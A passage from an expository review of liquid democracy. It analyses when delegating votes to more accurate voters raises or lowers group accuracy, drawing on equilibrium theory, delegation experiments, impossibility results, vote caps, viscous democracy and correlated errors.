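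In the group of nine, with one agent at 0.75 and eight at 0.7, direct voting is right with probability 0.908. No other voting weights do better, so direct voting is an equilibrium of the common-interest game. If one of the eight delegates to the best agent, the accuracy of the delegator's guru rises from 0.7 to 0.75, but the group's accuracy falls to 0.890. The delegator therefore gains 0.05 in the greedy game and loses 0.018 in the common-interest game.

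### Why bad profiles can be stable too

Suppose eight of the nine agents delegate directly to the ninth, the guru. If one of them takes back their vote, the guru still outvotes them eight to one. The group's accuracy doesn't change, so the agent gains nothing. The guru can't gain by delegating either, because anyone the guru delegated to would pass the votes back. All nine votes would be lost in a cycle, and a coin flip would decide the outcome.

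So this profile is an equilibrium too, whoever the guru is. If the guru is one of the agents with accuracy 0.7, the group is right with probability 0.700. The greedy game has no equilibrium this bad, because agents would switch from a guru with accuracy 0.7 to one with 0.75. With a shared objective, they have no reason to switch, because no agent can change the group's decision by switching alone. The common-interest game therefore has equilibria both above and below the greedy game's accuracy of 0.750.

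The guru can be outvoted only if at least five agents take back their votes at once. If only four did, the guru would still have five of the nine votes. With five, the guru has four votes and loses when all five agents vote the other way. If those five each have accuracy 0.7, the group's accuracy rises from 0.700 to about 0.749.

The agents can avoid this trap if they start from direct voting and delegate one at a time. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* describes such a model, by Armstrong and Larson, in which each agent sees the delegations already made and delegates only if this makes the group more accurate. The group of nine would then stay at 0.908. In the group of five, one weak agent would delegate to a strong one, raising the group's accuracy to 0.918, the highest a planner could achieve with whole votes.

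### Truth-seekers and partisans

The main model in *Information aggregation with delegation of votes*, by Dhillon, Kotsialou, Ravindran and Xefteris, is the election mentioned earlier, with two candidates and partisans of each. The other voters, called independents, want the right candidate to win, and each has a private piece of evidence that may be wrong. Voters can vote, abstain or delegate, and votes in a delegation cycle count as abstentions. The paper compares this system with direct democracy, in which voters can only vote or abstain, and with representative democracy, in which they can delegate only to people on a fixed list.

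The best equilibrium with free delegation is at least as accurate as the best equilibrium of either alternative. Partisans always vote for their own candidate, which leaves the independents playing a common-interest game. Voters who are free to delegate can also do everything the other two systems allow, so their best profile can't be worse. That profile is an equilibrium by McLennan's argument. The result holds even if nobody knows who is a partisan or how accurate the others are, although an independent may then delegate to a partisan by mistake.

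Partisans also give uninformed voters a useful role. If one candidate has two more partisans than the other, two uninformed independents can vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, regardless of their evidence. This cancels the partisan lead and leaves the decision to better-informed voters.

When there are no partisans and the group consists of one expert and colleagues who all have the same lower accuracy, the paper gives the exact number of colleagues who should delegate. It is the ratio of the expert's log-odds to a colleague's, rounded down, minus one, but never more than the expert needs for a bare majority of the votes. In the group of nine, the ratio is 1.3, so nobody should delegate. If the expert has accuracy 0.7 and the eight colleagues 0.6, the ratio is about 2.1, so one colleague should delegate.

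The paper gives no accuracies for this second group, but its definitions imply the following:

| Profile | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 0.757 |
| One colleague delegates to the expert | 0.759 |
| Two colleagues delegate to the expert, three to other colleagues | 0.720 |
| Everyone delegates to one colleague | 0.600 |

All but the first of these are equilibria. In the third profile, the expert has three votes and three colleagues have two each. Two votes would be the right number for the expert if the others had one each, but the excess delegation that gives the expert a third vote also gives colleagues a reason to pool their votes as a counterweight. The group can gain 0.002 from delegating well and lose 0.037 or more from delegating badly.

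The colleagues also face the coordination problem described earlier, since exactly one of the eight has to delegate.

### When voters can find the good equilibrium

Independent voters can coordinate easily if one of them is always right. Suppose a group has three partisans of candidate A, one partisan of candidate B, one independent expert who is always right and four less informed independents. If the four delegate to the expert, the expert has five of the nine votes and the right candidate always wins. None of the four has to guess what the others will do, because delegating to the expert never makes the result worse and sometimes corrects it.

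Delegating weakly dominates every other choice, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. If voters rule out dominated choices, and then rule out any that become dominated once others have done the same, they reach the right outcome in two rounds of reasoning.

Without delegation, two of the four would have to vote for B regardless of their evidence while the other two abstained. This would cancel the partisans' lead and let the expert decide. But if three vote for B or three abstain, the partisans can prevent the expert's choice from winning, and the four have no obvious way to divide the roles.

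A fallible expert is enough if their log-odds exceed the combined log-odds of all the other independents. But this is also the condition under which a group without partisans can't beat its best member. When such a group can beat its best member, dominance doesn't determine who should delegate and who should vote.

### Some delegation always helps if some voters know almost nothing

Mooers and colleagues study a model without partisans in which everyone knows who the experts are and how accurate they are. Each non-expert's accuracy is somewhere between 0.5 and the experts' level, and only that voter knows it. A delegated vote goes to an expert picked at random. They prove that in a group of any finite size with at least two non-experts, some equilibrium with delegation is strictly more accurate than having everyone vote.

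To see why, suppose that everyone votes in a group with an odd number of members, and consider a non-expert whose accuracy is barely above 0.5. This person's choice matters only if the others are evenly split. Voting then amounts to tossing a coin. An expert is still more likely to be right than wrong, even given the even split, because experts are more accurate than the average voter. The non-expert would therefore do better to delegate, so having everyone vote is not an equilibrium. By McLennan's argument the best profile is an equilibrium, so it must be a different profile, one that involves some delegation and is more accurate. (The proof also covers even-sized groups.)

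The same reasoning doesn't work for abstention. If the poorly informed voter abstains and the others split evenly, a coin toss decides, and the toss is about as accurate as that voter's own judgement. Everyone voting can therefore be an equilibrium even when abstention is allowed, and for some groups no equilibrium with abstention is better.

The theorem depends on some voters being close to guessing. With one expert in an odd-sized group, delegation can't improve on direct voting if twice the least accurate voter's log-odds exceeds the expert's log-odds. The group of nine gains nothing from delegation because twice 0.85 is well above 1.10.

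### The first experiment

Mooers and colleagues tested whether people delegate as sparingly as the theory requires, using Zoom sessions with 300 participants, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. A prize was in either a green or a purple box. Each participant received a message naming a colour and learned how likely the message was to be right. This probability was 70% for experts and drawn at random between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Groups had either five members, including one expert, or fifteen members, including three experts. Experts had to vote, while the others could vote or delegate in some rounds and vote or abstain in others.

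The researchers calculated what the best equilibrium would achieve:

| | Groups of five | Groups of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone votes | 0.717 | 0.832 |
| Best accuracy with delegation | 0.731 | 0.843 |
| Share of non-experts who should delegate | 22% | 16% |
| Best accuracy with abstention | 0.724 | 0.849 |
| Share of non-experts who should abstain | 40% | 40% |

In groups of five, a participant should delegate only if their message is less than 54.3% reliable. Someone whose message is 60% reliable should vote, even though everyone knows the expert's message is more reliable.

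The experiment had two designs with 150 participants each. In the first, participants played 20 rounds under each of two sets of rules. In the second, they played 40 rounds under one set of rules, and the computer could require everyone to vote. When it did, the researchers also got the votes of people who had wanted to delegate or abstain.

Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as in the best equilibrium, but they abstained about as often as they should. Groups of five also have an equilibrium in which everybody delegates. Participants weren't simply playing that one, since only 7 of the 90 who could delegate in these groups always did so.

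Delegation produced fewer correct decisions than universal voting in three of four comparisons, while abstention did at least as well as universal voting in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, mainly because the rules usually led to the same decision. The researchers therefore simulated the experiment 100,000 times by drawing participants at random from their data, and compared two rules only on the decisions where they led to different results. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of five and 67% of those with groups of fifteen. It was right more often than abstention in only 44% of those with groups of five and 31% of those with groups of fifteen.

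Mooers and colleagues write in their introduction that universal voting was right more than two thirds of the time when it disagreed with delegation. Their detailed results show a smaller gap. In groups of five, the most likely split was 54% to 46% in favour of universal voting. Since the two rules disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, delegation lowered these groups' accuracy by roughly two percentage points. With groups of five, universal voting did better in 85% of simulations of the first design, but in only 55% of simulations of the second.

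The evidence for excessive delegation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The potential gain was also small, at most 1.7 percentage points under either rule.

### The second experiment

Stating everyone's accuracy as a number might encourage delegation, because people can easily compare 55% with 70%. In a second experiment, with 550 online participants, nobody knew these numbers. Participants watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether a small fraction of them was drifting left or right. The fraction was 5% in groups of 5 and 15, and 3% in groups of 125. Each participant then chose between voting and delegating, or between voting and abstaining. The experts were the 20% of the group with the best results on the last 40 tasks, and they had to vote.

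People again delegated much more than they abstained, more than twice as often in groups of 5 and 60% more often in groups of 15. Universal voting was the most accurate rule at every group size, with abstention slightly behind and delegation last. In simulations like those for the first experiment, universal voting beat delegation in 87% of cases for groups of 5, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for groups of 125. It beat abstention in 58%, 69% and 48% of cases, respectively.

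Participants judged their own accuracy well but overestimated the experts' accuracy. In the easier version of the task, they believed on average that they were right 58% of the time, when the true figure was 59%. They believed the experts were right 71% of the time, but the experts were right 63% of the time, compared with 58% for the other participants.

This mistake explains some of the delegation, but probably not most of it. With one expert at 63% and four others at 58%, the single-expert formula implies that nobody should delegate. If the expert's accuracy really were 71%, one of the four should delegate. Overestimating the experts can't explain why people delegated more than they abstained, because the difference remained after the researchers controlled for these beliefs.

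### Why people delegate so much

Participants in the first experiment delegated too much but abstained about as much as they should. Abstaining may feel irresponsible in a way that delegating to an expert does not, but that would explain too little abstention rather than too much delegation.

People may also distrust the other non-experts. Someone who thinks too many ill-informed people are voting will want to strengthen the experts by delegating rather than abstain and leave the decision to those voters. But after each round of the first experiment, participants learned how many people had delegated or abstained. They hardly responded to this information, though they should have if they were worried about the others.

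Mooers and colleagues favour two other explanations. The first is correlation neglect, which here means overlooking that an expert with five votes still contributes only one piece of evidence. The second is what they call equilibrium neglect, which means that people compare themselves with the expert and forget about everyone else. If the expert and one other person were the only voters, delegating to the expert would always be sensible. Abstaining makes people think about the rest of the group because they consider who will be left to vote.

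The behaviour of well-informed participants fits equilibrium neglect. In groups of five, participants whose messages were at least 65% reliable chose to delegate 37% of the time when they could, but chose to abstain only 9% of the time when they could. In groups of fifteen, the figures were 27% and 13%. Someone who compares only their own 66% reliability with an expert's 70% will delegate. But correlation neglect could produce the same behaviour, so these figures don't establish that equilibrium neglect is the cause.

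A thought experiment in the paper suggests a way to separate correlation neglect from equilibrium neglect. One person would receive all the votes and divide them among computer players of known accuracy. Equilibrium neglect couldn't play a role because there would be no other people's choices to forget. If the person still gave too many votes to the most accurate players, correlation neglect would be the likely cause. If they spread the votes sensibly, equilibrium neglect would better explain the groups' results. A second version would ask the person only which players should vote and which should abstain, to test whether this wording leads them to spread power more evenly.

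### Abstaining instead of delegating

When someone abstains, everyone who still votes gains influence in proportion to the votes they cast. Abstention can therefore do some of the work of delegation without making anyone a dictator among many voters. In the three example groups, it does all of the work that delegation of whole votes can do:

| Group | Everyone votes | Best with whole-vote delegation | Best with abstention |
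|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents (two at 0.9, three at 0.6) | 0.877 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Nine agents (one at 0.75, eight at 0.7) | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Seven agents (five at 0.9, two at 0.6) | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

Two weak agents should abstain in the group of five, and both weak agents should abstain in the group of seven. When agents delegate whole votes, the group of seven reaches an accuracy of 0.991 only if the two weak agents delegate to each other in the loop described earlier, which amounts to abstaining. This is the best achievable outcome, so it is an equilibrium when agents want the group to be right.

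Delegation is better than abstention when one voter deserves more weight than the others but the others' votes should still count. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* gives the example of four experts with accuracies 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. The group should follow the first expert unless all three others disagree. One uninformed voter who can delegate is enough to achieve this, although the paper states that it takes three. If that voter delegates to the first expert, the weights are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the group is right with probability 0.821. With abstention, the best result is 0.807, when the least accurate expert and the uninformed voter abstain.

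Mistakes usually do less harm with abstention than with delegation. Mooers and colleagues calculated what happens if everyone in their first experiment uses the same wrong cut-off for giving up their vote. The group did worse than under universal voting more often, and by a larger margin, with delegation than with abstention, though the losses were small in both cases.

They also used an example with one expert and two equally informed non-experts to check whether their assumptions had put delegation at a disadvantage. They considered costly information, voters with conflicting aims, and non-experts who tend to make the same mistakes. None of these changes clearly favoured delegation. For instance, delegating saves people the cost of acquiring information, but leaves the group with less to draw on.

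### Casting part of a vote

Abstention becomes more powerful if people can cast a fraction of their vote. Strnad shows that voters can then reproduce the log-odds weights without transferring any votes. Each voter casts a fraction equal to their own log-odds divided by a number that is the same for everyone. Most of the votes go unused, but this doesn't affect the outcome because only the proportions between the weights matter.

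Suppose the reference number in the group of five is 2.20, the log-odds of the strong agents. Each strong agent then casts a full vote, and each weak agent casts about 0.18 of a vote. These weights are proportional to the agents' log-odds, so the group reaches its maximum accuracy of 0.927.

Each voter needs to know only their own accuracy and the reference number. If nobody knows how accurate the best voter is, they can agree on a reference number that is certainly high enough. With a reference number of 20, the scheme is optimal unless someone's chance of error is below about two in a billion. Even then, the group's chance of error is at most about two in a billion.

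Strnad applies the idea to the first experiment by Mooers and colleagues, where everyone knew that the experts were 70% accurate. A participant with a 55% message would cast about 0.24 of a vote, and one with a 65% message about 0.73. A calculation from the definitions gives groups of five a 0.741 probability of being right, compared with 0.731 in the best equilibrium with delegation and 0.717 under universal voting.

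Transferring votes requires much more knowledge. To delegate well, a voter generally has to know who else will vote, how many votes each of them will hold and how accurate they all are. The voter needs to know how these things stand once everyone else has delegated, which is impossible if they all choose at once.

Strnad solves this problem for cases where votes are divisible, delegations are public and the links between people who know one another's accuracy connect the whole group. Everyone first divides their votes among the people they know, including themselves, in proportion to log-odds. Everyone can then work out each member's accuracy from these divisions and delegate again with the right weights for the whole group. The method works in theory, but it is demanding for voters, who could get the same result by holding back part of their own vote.

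Partial abstention still depends on people knowing how accurate they are. In the dots experiment, people judged their accuracy correctly on average, but their accuracy on a set of tasks barely predicted whether they chose to vote. If several people rely on the same source, each also has to know how many others use it, so that together they don't give it too much weight. The experiments allowed only whole votes, and nobody seems to have tested whether people would choose suitable fractions.

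Partisans cause a different problem, because they have no reason to abstain. Suppose one of three voters is a partisan, who is equally likely to support either candidate. Each of the other two wants the right candidate to win, and is equally likely to know who that is or to have no idea. (This simplifies an example in *Information aggregation with delegation of votes*, where these two might also be partisans.) If only one of them knows the answer and the partisan supports the wrong candidate, the vote is tied when the uninformed voter abstains. But if the uninformed voter delegates to the informed one, the right candidate wins two to one. Overall, delegation raises the probability of a correct decision from 0.75 to 0.875. The uninformed voter doesn't need to know whether the other is informed, because if neither knows the answer, they delegate to each other, their votes cancel and the partisan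 is still right half of the time.

No rule that gives everyone equal voting power can match this, even if voters can cast fractions of a vote. When everyone wants the right outcome but accuracies are private, the paper finds cases where casting fractional votes does better than delegation. It therefore recommends allowing both.

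## Large groups and correlated errors

If members err independently and are clearly better than chance, a large group that votes directly is almost always right. With 1,001 voters of accuracy 0.6, the probability of a wrong majority is below one in a billion. Delegation can't noticeably improve on this accuracy, but it can greatly reduce it. The main question for large groups is therefore whether members can delegate without losing the accuracy of direct voting.

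### Do no harm and positive gain

Kahng and colleagues set two tests for a delegation rule. Both concern the gain in group accuracy over direct voting.

A rule does no harm if its worst possible loss shrinks to zero as groups grow. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there must be a size beyond which no group loses more than $\varepsilon$, though smaller groups may still lose a lot.

A rule has positive gain if there is a fixed $\gamma > 0$ such that, at every large enough group size, at least one group gains $\gamma$ or more. This requirement is weak and is meant mainly to exclude the rule of never delegating, which trivially does no harm.

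A large gain is possible only if direct voting does badly, which requires an average accuracy near or below one half. Suppose a group consists of pairs, each with one member of accuracy 0.3 and one of accuracy 0.7. Direct voting is then no better than chance. If every weaker member delegates to their partner, the remaining voters all have accuracy 0.7 and two votes each, so the group's accuracy approaches 1 as the number of pairs grows. The greedy delegation game assumes that nobody is worse than chance, so large groups can gain much in that game only if most members are barely better than chance.

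### Why local rules fail

In the model of Kahng and colleagues, a voter approves of a neighbour whose accuracy exceeds their own by more than a fixed margin. Voters delegate only to neighbours they approve of, so cycles can't form. A delegation rule is local if each voter's choice depends only on who their neighbours are and which ones they approve of. Examples are "delegate to a random approved neighbour" and "delegate only if you approve of fewer than half of your neighbours".

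Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule passes both tests on all networks, even though every delegation goes to someone more accurate. For example, if all the outer voters delegate in the star network described earlier, with a centre at 0.8 and everyone else at 2/3, the group's loss in accuracy compared with direct voting approaches 0.2 as the group grows.

A more cautious rule, under which voters with one approved neighbour delegate only a fifth of the time, would be safe in that star. Even when the centre is wrong, the 80% who still vote directly produce a correct majority, since 0.8 × 2/3 is about 53% of all votes. But a local rule delegates at the same rate whatever the voters' accuracy. If the outer voters have accuracy 0.6, their correct votes make up only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the total, so the group is wrong whenever the centre is, and the loss is again 0.2 in the limit. Delegating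 only 1% of the time doesn't help either, because if the outer voters have accuracy 0.504, their correct votes make up just 49.9% of the total, while the probability that direct voting is correct still approaches 1 as the group grows.

The general argument works the same way. A rule with positive gain must sometimes delegate, so there must be some numbers $k$ and $m$ such that a voter who approves of $k$ out of $m$ neighbours delegates with a probability $\rho > 0$. Now take a very large number of voters who all know the same $k$ central voters and approve of them. Each also knows $m-k$ others exactly as accurate as themselves. Let their accuracy lie between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{1}{2(1-\rho)}$. Direct voting then succeeds almost surely, but with delegation the group fails whenever all the central voters are wrong. If these have accuracy $q_c$, this happens with probability

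$$(1-q_c)^k,$$

which doesn't shrink as more outer voters join. With three central voters at 0.6, for example, the loss is at least 0.064 at any large size. This is a simplified version that requires a fairly small approval margin. The published proof covers all margins below 1 by making the outer voters worse than chance and adding voters who know nobody.

Caragiannis and Micha strengthened the criticism in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, reporting cases where natural local rules do much worse than either direct voting or a common dictator. According to *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, both delegation and direct voting are almost always wrong in Caragiannis and Micha's construction, while a dictator is right with a constant probability, so delegation clearly loses only to the dictator.

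Delegation can do worse than both direct voting and the group's most accurate member. Suppose 1,000 voters with accuracy 0.55 are all connected to one voter with accuracy 0.6, and an expert with accuracy 0.9 is connected to nobody. If everyone who has an approved neighbour delegates to one, the 0.6 voter decides the outcome, and the group is right 60% of the time. Direct voting would be right more than 99.9% of the time, and the expert alone 90% of the time.

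### Networks without a centre

The impossibility result depends on networks in which a few people are known to very many others. In *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) prove that simple local rules can avoid doing harm on several kinds of network where connections are spread more evenly. These include networks in which everyone knows everyone, random networks in which all voters have the same number of neighbours, and networks that limit how many neighbours anyone has. Under these rules, a voter with enough approved neighbours delegates to one of them at random. If the average accuracy is just below one half and enough voters delegate, the rules also produce a real gain.

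They give two conditions, each enough to prevent harm. One limits the weight of any single guru. The other requires that nobody's accuracy be close to 0 or 1 and that fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ voters delegate. The number of correct votes under direct voting varies by roughly $\sqrt{n}$ by chance, so a much smaller number of delegations rarely changes the result.

Having few neighbours helps because chains of approved delegations are short. If accuracies lie between 0.5 and 1 and each delegation must raise accuracy by at least 0.1, a chain has at most five steps. If nobody has more than three neighbours, a guru can then collect at most 94 votes, however large the group is.

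Neither limit applies in the greedy delegation game, because agents look at the accuracy of the guru at the end of the chain. In the earlier example of nine agents in a row, nobody knew more than two others, yet the most accurate agent collected all nine votes.

### A limit on the largest weight

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Adam Berinsky, Daniel Halpern and colleagues) questions whether worst-case networks describe how people delegate. In its model, anyone can delegate to anyone, and both accuracies and delegations are random. "Do no harm" here means that the loss is almost certainly negligible in large groups. "Positive gain" becomes more demanding, because the gain must come close to 1 for some distribution of accuracies.

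Their central lemma gives two conditions that together ensure no harm:

- The largest weight held by any guru becomes a vanishing share of all votes as the group grows.
- Delegation raises the expected number of correct votes by at least a fixed share of the group.

To see why the largest weight matters, let $w_i$ and $q_i$ be the weight and accuracy of guru $i$, and let $W$ be the largest weight. Since the gurus err independently, the variance of the number of correct votes is

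$$\sum_i w_i^2\, q_i(1-q_i) \;\le\; \frac{W}{4}\sum_i w_i \;\le\; \frac{Wn}{4}.$$

The standard deviation is therefore at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{W/n}$ as a share of all votes. In a group of 10,000 whose heaviest guru has 100 votes, this limit is 5%. If one guru has all the votes, the standard deviation can be as high as 50%.

When $W/n$ goes to zero, the share of correct votes settles near its expected value. If direct voting is usually right, its expected share of correct votes can't be far below one half. Delegation raises that expected share by a fixed margin, so the group is almost certainly right with delegation. If direct voting is usually wrong, delegation can't make the group much less accurate.

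Berinsky and colleagues prove that three models of delegation do no harm and have positive gain when accuracies follow any continuous distribution.

In the first, upward delegation, each voter delegates with a fixed probability $p$, choosing at random among all those who are more accurate. One can build such a group by adding voters from the most accurate to the least. Each newcomer either becomes a guru or joins an existing guru's followers, with a probability proportional to how many votes that guru already has. Popular gurus thus become more popular, but new gurus keep appearing. The proof shows that the largest weight almost certainly stays below $n^\delta$ for some $\delta < 1$. Their formula for expected weights gives these shares of the votes for the most accurate voter:

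| Probability of delegating | 10,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 26% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The theorem covers every probability below 1, but at 0.9 even a million voters are not enough to make the largest share small.

In the second model, less accurate voters are more likely to delegate, but they pick their delegate at random. Accuracy improves because the members who still vote, the gurus, are more accurate on average than the whole group. For an example simpler than the theorem's continuous distribution of accuracies, suppose half the members have accuracy 0.7 and delegate with probability 0.2, while the other half have accuracy 0.25 and delegate with probability 0.6. The group's average accuracy is 0.475, so a large group almost always decides wrongly if everyone votes directly. With delegation, about two thirds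 of the gurus come from the more accurate half. This raises the gurus' average accuracy to about 0.55, so a large group almost always decides correctly.

Weights stay small in this model because each voter has few followers. If 40% of voters delegate at random, each voter has an average of 0.4 direct followers, and each of those has an average of 0.4 more. Delegation chains therefore tend to be short, and the largest weight grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the group's size.

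In the third model, each voter delegates with a fixed probability and is more likely to choose an accurate voter, though anyone can be chosen. This preference is continuous and therefore bounded, so the most accurate voter can be only a limited number of times more likely to be chosen than the least accurate. Weights again grow logarithmically.

### How 168 people delegated

Berinsky and colleagues also ran six experiments with 168 participants in groups of 14 to 50. They recruited in places such as classrooms and company workshops, because participants needed to know something about one another. Each task had eight yes-or-no questions on one topic, such as recognising landmarks or predicting football results. Before seeing the questions, participants chose either to answer them or to name someone else to answer for them. Those who delegated answered the questions later, so the researchers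 could compare delegation with direct voting in the same group.

Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases. Less accurate people delegated more often, and the odds of delegating fell by about a fifth for each 0.1 increase in accuracy. More accurate people were also more likely to receive delegations, but the correlation was weak (rank correlation 0.17). The results fit the second and third models better than the first, because people didn't delegate only to people more accurate than themselves.

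About 5% of those who voted rather than delegating received five or more delegations. Only one of the 32 cases examined showed evidence of concentrated power, although in one experiment a single participant received more than half of the votes. There were only four delegation cycles, each involving two people. The researchers conclude that, overall, delegation was more likely than direct voting to find the truth.

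This is more encouraging than the experiments by Mooers and colleagues, in which delegation usually did worse. Participants in those experiments were strangers and could delegate only to a few designated experts, which makes votes much more likely to concentrate in a few hands. But groups of 50 are too small to show whether the largest share of votes held by one person would shrink toward zero among thousands of people, and the members of these groups had no money at stake.

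Evidence from larger organisations is less reassuring. In the German Pirate Party, a linguistics professor collected so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* compared his vote to a decree. Later research found, however, that the party's most powerful voters generally used their power reasonably. Strnad cites a study of 21 online organisations. In 17 of them, fewer than ten token holders or fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the voting rights. Members of these organisations can buy votes, so delegation is only partly responsible for this concentration.

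### Why equilibrium delegation breaks the limit

*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the theory, describes decentralised delegation as "inherently self-regulatory". That is true of voters who behave as in the three models, but not of agents in the greedy delegation game.

On a connected network with a single best agent, the largest weight at equilibrium is $n$, so one agent holds all the votes however large the group becomes. This fails the lemma's first condition, although delegation satisfies the second by raising the expected number of correct votes. The bottom row of the table above shows the same outcome, with all the votes going to the most accurate voter when everyone who can delegate to someone better does so. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that some voters keep their votes even without a strategic reason to.

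If the members are clearly better than chance, the accuracy of direct voting approaches 1 as the group grows, so the loss from greedy delegation approaches $1-q^*$, where $q^*$ is the best agent's accuracy. Greedy delegation therefore fails the do-no-harm test whenever $q^*$ stays below some fixed bound less than 1.

Letting the most accurate agent decide can avoid harm if larger groups contain ever better experts. Suppose accuracies are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The best of 100 agents has an expected accuracy of about 0.995, and the loss from letting that agent decide approaches zero as the group grows. If accuracies are spread between 0.5 and 0.9 instead, the loss approaches 0.1. The limit on the largest weight is therefore sufficient to prevent harm but not necessary.

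Exact ties can also help. If five sevenths of a group have accuracy 0.9 and the rest have 0.6, then as the group grows, the accuracy of the best equilibrium approaches 1, but the accuracy of the worst stays at 0.9.

### Capping the votes one person can hold

Kahng and colleagues avoid their impossibility result with a rule called GreedyCap, which isn't local. A central planner finds the voter whom the most people approve of and assigns that voter as many of these people's votes as the cap allows. The planner then sets aside that voter and the people whose votes were assigned, and repeats this with everyone who remains.

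GreedyCap does no harm and has positive gain if every accuracy stays a fixed distance from 0 and 1. To see why this condition matters, suppose $k$ voters are always right, $k-1$ are always wrong, and the last two have accuracies of 1/3 and 2/3. Under direct voting, the group is right if at least one of these two is right, which has probability 7/9. If the weaker one delegates to the stronger, the probability falls to 2/3. The loss is the same for every $k$, so it doesn't shrink as the group grows.

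The theorem also requires the cap to grow more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is only about 3.7 for a million voters. Berinsky and colleagues can allow far larger weights because delegation in their models always raises average accuracy substantially, while GreedyCap has to work even when delegation barely raises it.

A cap can also improve equilibria in small groups. In the group of nine, suppose the voting platform refuses any delegation that would take a guru over the cap, and that agents who can't delegate to the best agent cast their own votes. The definitions then give:

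| Most votes one agent may hold | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.908 |
| 2 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 0.790 |
| 5 or more | 0.750 |

Accuracy with caps of two to four votes could be lower than these figures, because agents with accuracy 0.7 lose nothing by delegating to one another. With a cap of three, for example, it can fall to 0.805. In the group of seven, a cap of two raises the accuracy of the worst equilibrium from 0.900 to 0.972.

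In the group of five, however, a cap can lower accuracy. Suppose the cap is two and one strong agent delegates to the other. The strong guru cannot accept any more votes, so the three weak agents hold the remaining three. If one of them delegates to another, the gurus' weights are 2, 2 and 1, with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the group is right with probability 0.792. Without a cap, the group's accuracy at equilibrium is never below 0.9.

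### Votes that shrink along a chain

In viscous democracy, a vote loses a fixed proportion of its weight each time someone passes it on. A guru's own vote has weight 1, a direct follower's vote has weight $f$, a vote two steps away has weight $f^2$, and so on, where $f$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $f = 1$ gives ordinary liquid democracy, while with $f = 0$ only the gurus' own votes count.

The example from *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* mentioned earlier has nine voters and three gurus. Guru A, with accuracy 0.9, stands at the end of a chain of five voters. Gurus B and C, with accuracy 0.8, have one direct follower each. Their weights are

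$$w_A = 1+f+f^2+f^3+f^4, \qquad w_B = w_C = 1+f.$$

If votes don't shrink, A outvotes B and C by five to four, so the group is right with probability 0.9. If $f = 0.8$, A's weight falls to 3.36, while B and C have 1.8 each and can outvote A together. The group then decides by a majority of the three gurus, which is right with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.96 + 0.1 \times 0.64 = 0.928.$$

The change happens at $f \approx 0.848$, where A weighs exactly as much as B and C combined. Making votes shrink faster than this has no effect, because the same coalitions still win.

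The improvement depends on B and C being good enough to overrule A together. If they had accuracy 0.4, the same shrinkage would reduce the group's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.592. (The paper gives 0.772, which doesn't match its own definitions.)

A moderate factor is sometimes best. Suppose six gurus with accuracy 0.8 have four direct followers each, while three gurus who toss coins are each at the end of a chain of 30 voters. Ordinary liquid democracy gives the coin-tossers three quarters of the votes, and the group's accuracy is about 0.55. Counting only the gurus' own votes raises it to 0.91. Factors between 0.25 and 0.5 raise it to 0.94, because the direct followers' votes still count in part, while votes from far down the chains count for almost nothing.

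In simulations with 100 voters, strong shrinkage usually worked best when mean accuracy was above one half, and no shrinkage when it was below. Choosing the best shrinkage factor improved accuracy by up to 10–20%. The paper acknowledges that the method violates one person, one vote, and recommends it for uses such as group forecasts rather than public elections.

Shrinkage does not change the greedy equilibrium if agents care only about their guru's accuracy. In the group of nine, everyone still delegates to the best agent, who decides alone because nobody else casts a vote. If agents also care how much weight their vote keeps, the outcome can change. With $f = 0.9$, delegating to the best agent is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, less than the 0.7 from voting directly. All nine would then vote directly and reach an accuracy of 0.908.

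### When one report misleads many voters

Delegation has more room to help when voters' errors are correlated. So far the errors have been independent, which makes direct voting nearly perfect in large groups. Suppose instead that a misleading report appears one time in ten and lowers everyone's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.4. Most voters are then wrong at the same time, so direct voting can't be right more than about 90% of the time, however many people vote. If one agent ignores such reports and has accuracy 0.95, the greedy equilibrium gives that agent every vote and beats direct voting.

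Correlated errors also make it harder to know whom to delegate to. In a model by Gilbert and colleagues, voters must delegate before a public signal, such as an audit report, arrives. The signal has two equally likely values, and each voter has a separate accuracy for each value. In their first example, one voter has accuracies of 1 and 0.4, an average of 0.7, while everyone else has 0.6 in both cases. If all the others delegate to the voter with the higher average, the group is right with probability 0.7. If everyone votes directly, that probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

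Much of this loss comes from creating a dictator, which would do harm even without a signal. A variant calculated from the same definitions separates the two problems. In it, half of a large group has accuracy 0.6 whatever the signal. The other half has accuracy 0.45 after one signal and 0.9 after the other, which averages 0.675. Under direct voting, the group's mean accuracy is 0.525 after the first signal and 0.75 after the second, so the majority is almost always right.

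If each member of the steady half delegates to a different member of the other half, every delegation goes to someone who is more accurate on average, and no guru holds more than two votes. But after the first signal all the gurus have accuracy 0.45, so the group is almost certainly wrong. Its overall accuracy falls from nearly 1 to about one half. Keeping every guru's weight small therefore doesn't prevent harm when one event can mislead all the gurus at once.

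Delegating to less accurate voters can also make a large group more accurate. In another example from Gilbert and colleagues, half the voters always have accuracy 0.6, and the other half have accuracy 0.3 or 1 depending on the signal, for an average of 0.65. If everyone votes directly, the group is right only about half the time. If each voter with varying accuracy delegates to a different voter with constant accuracy, the group's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows.

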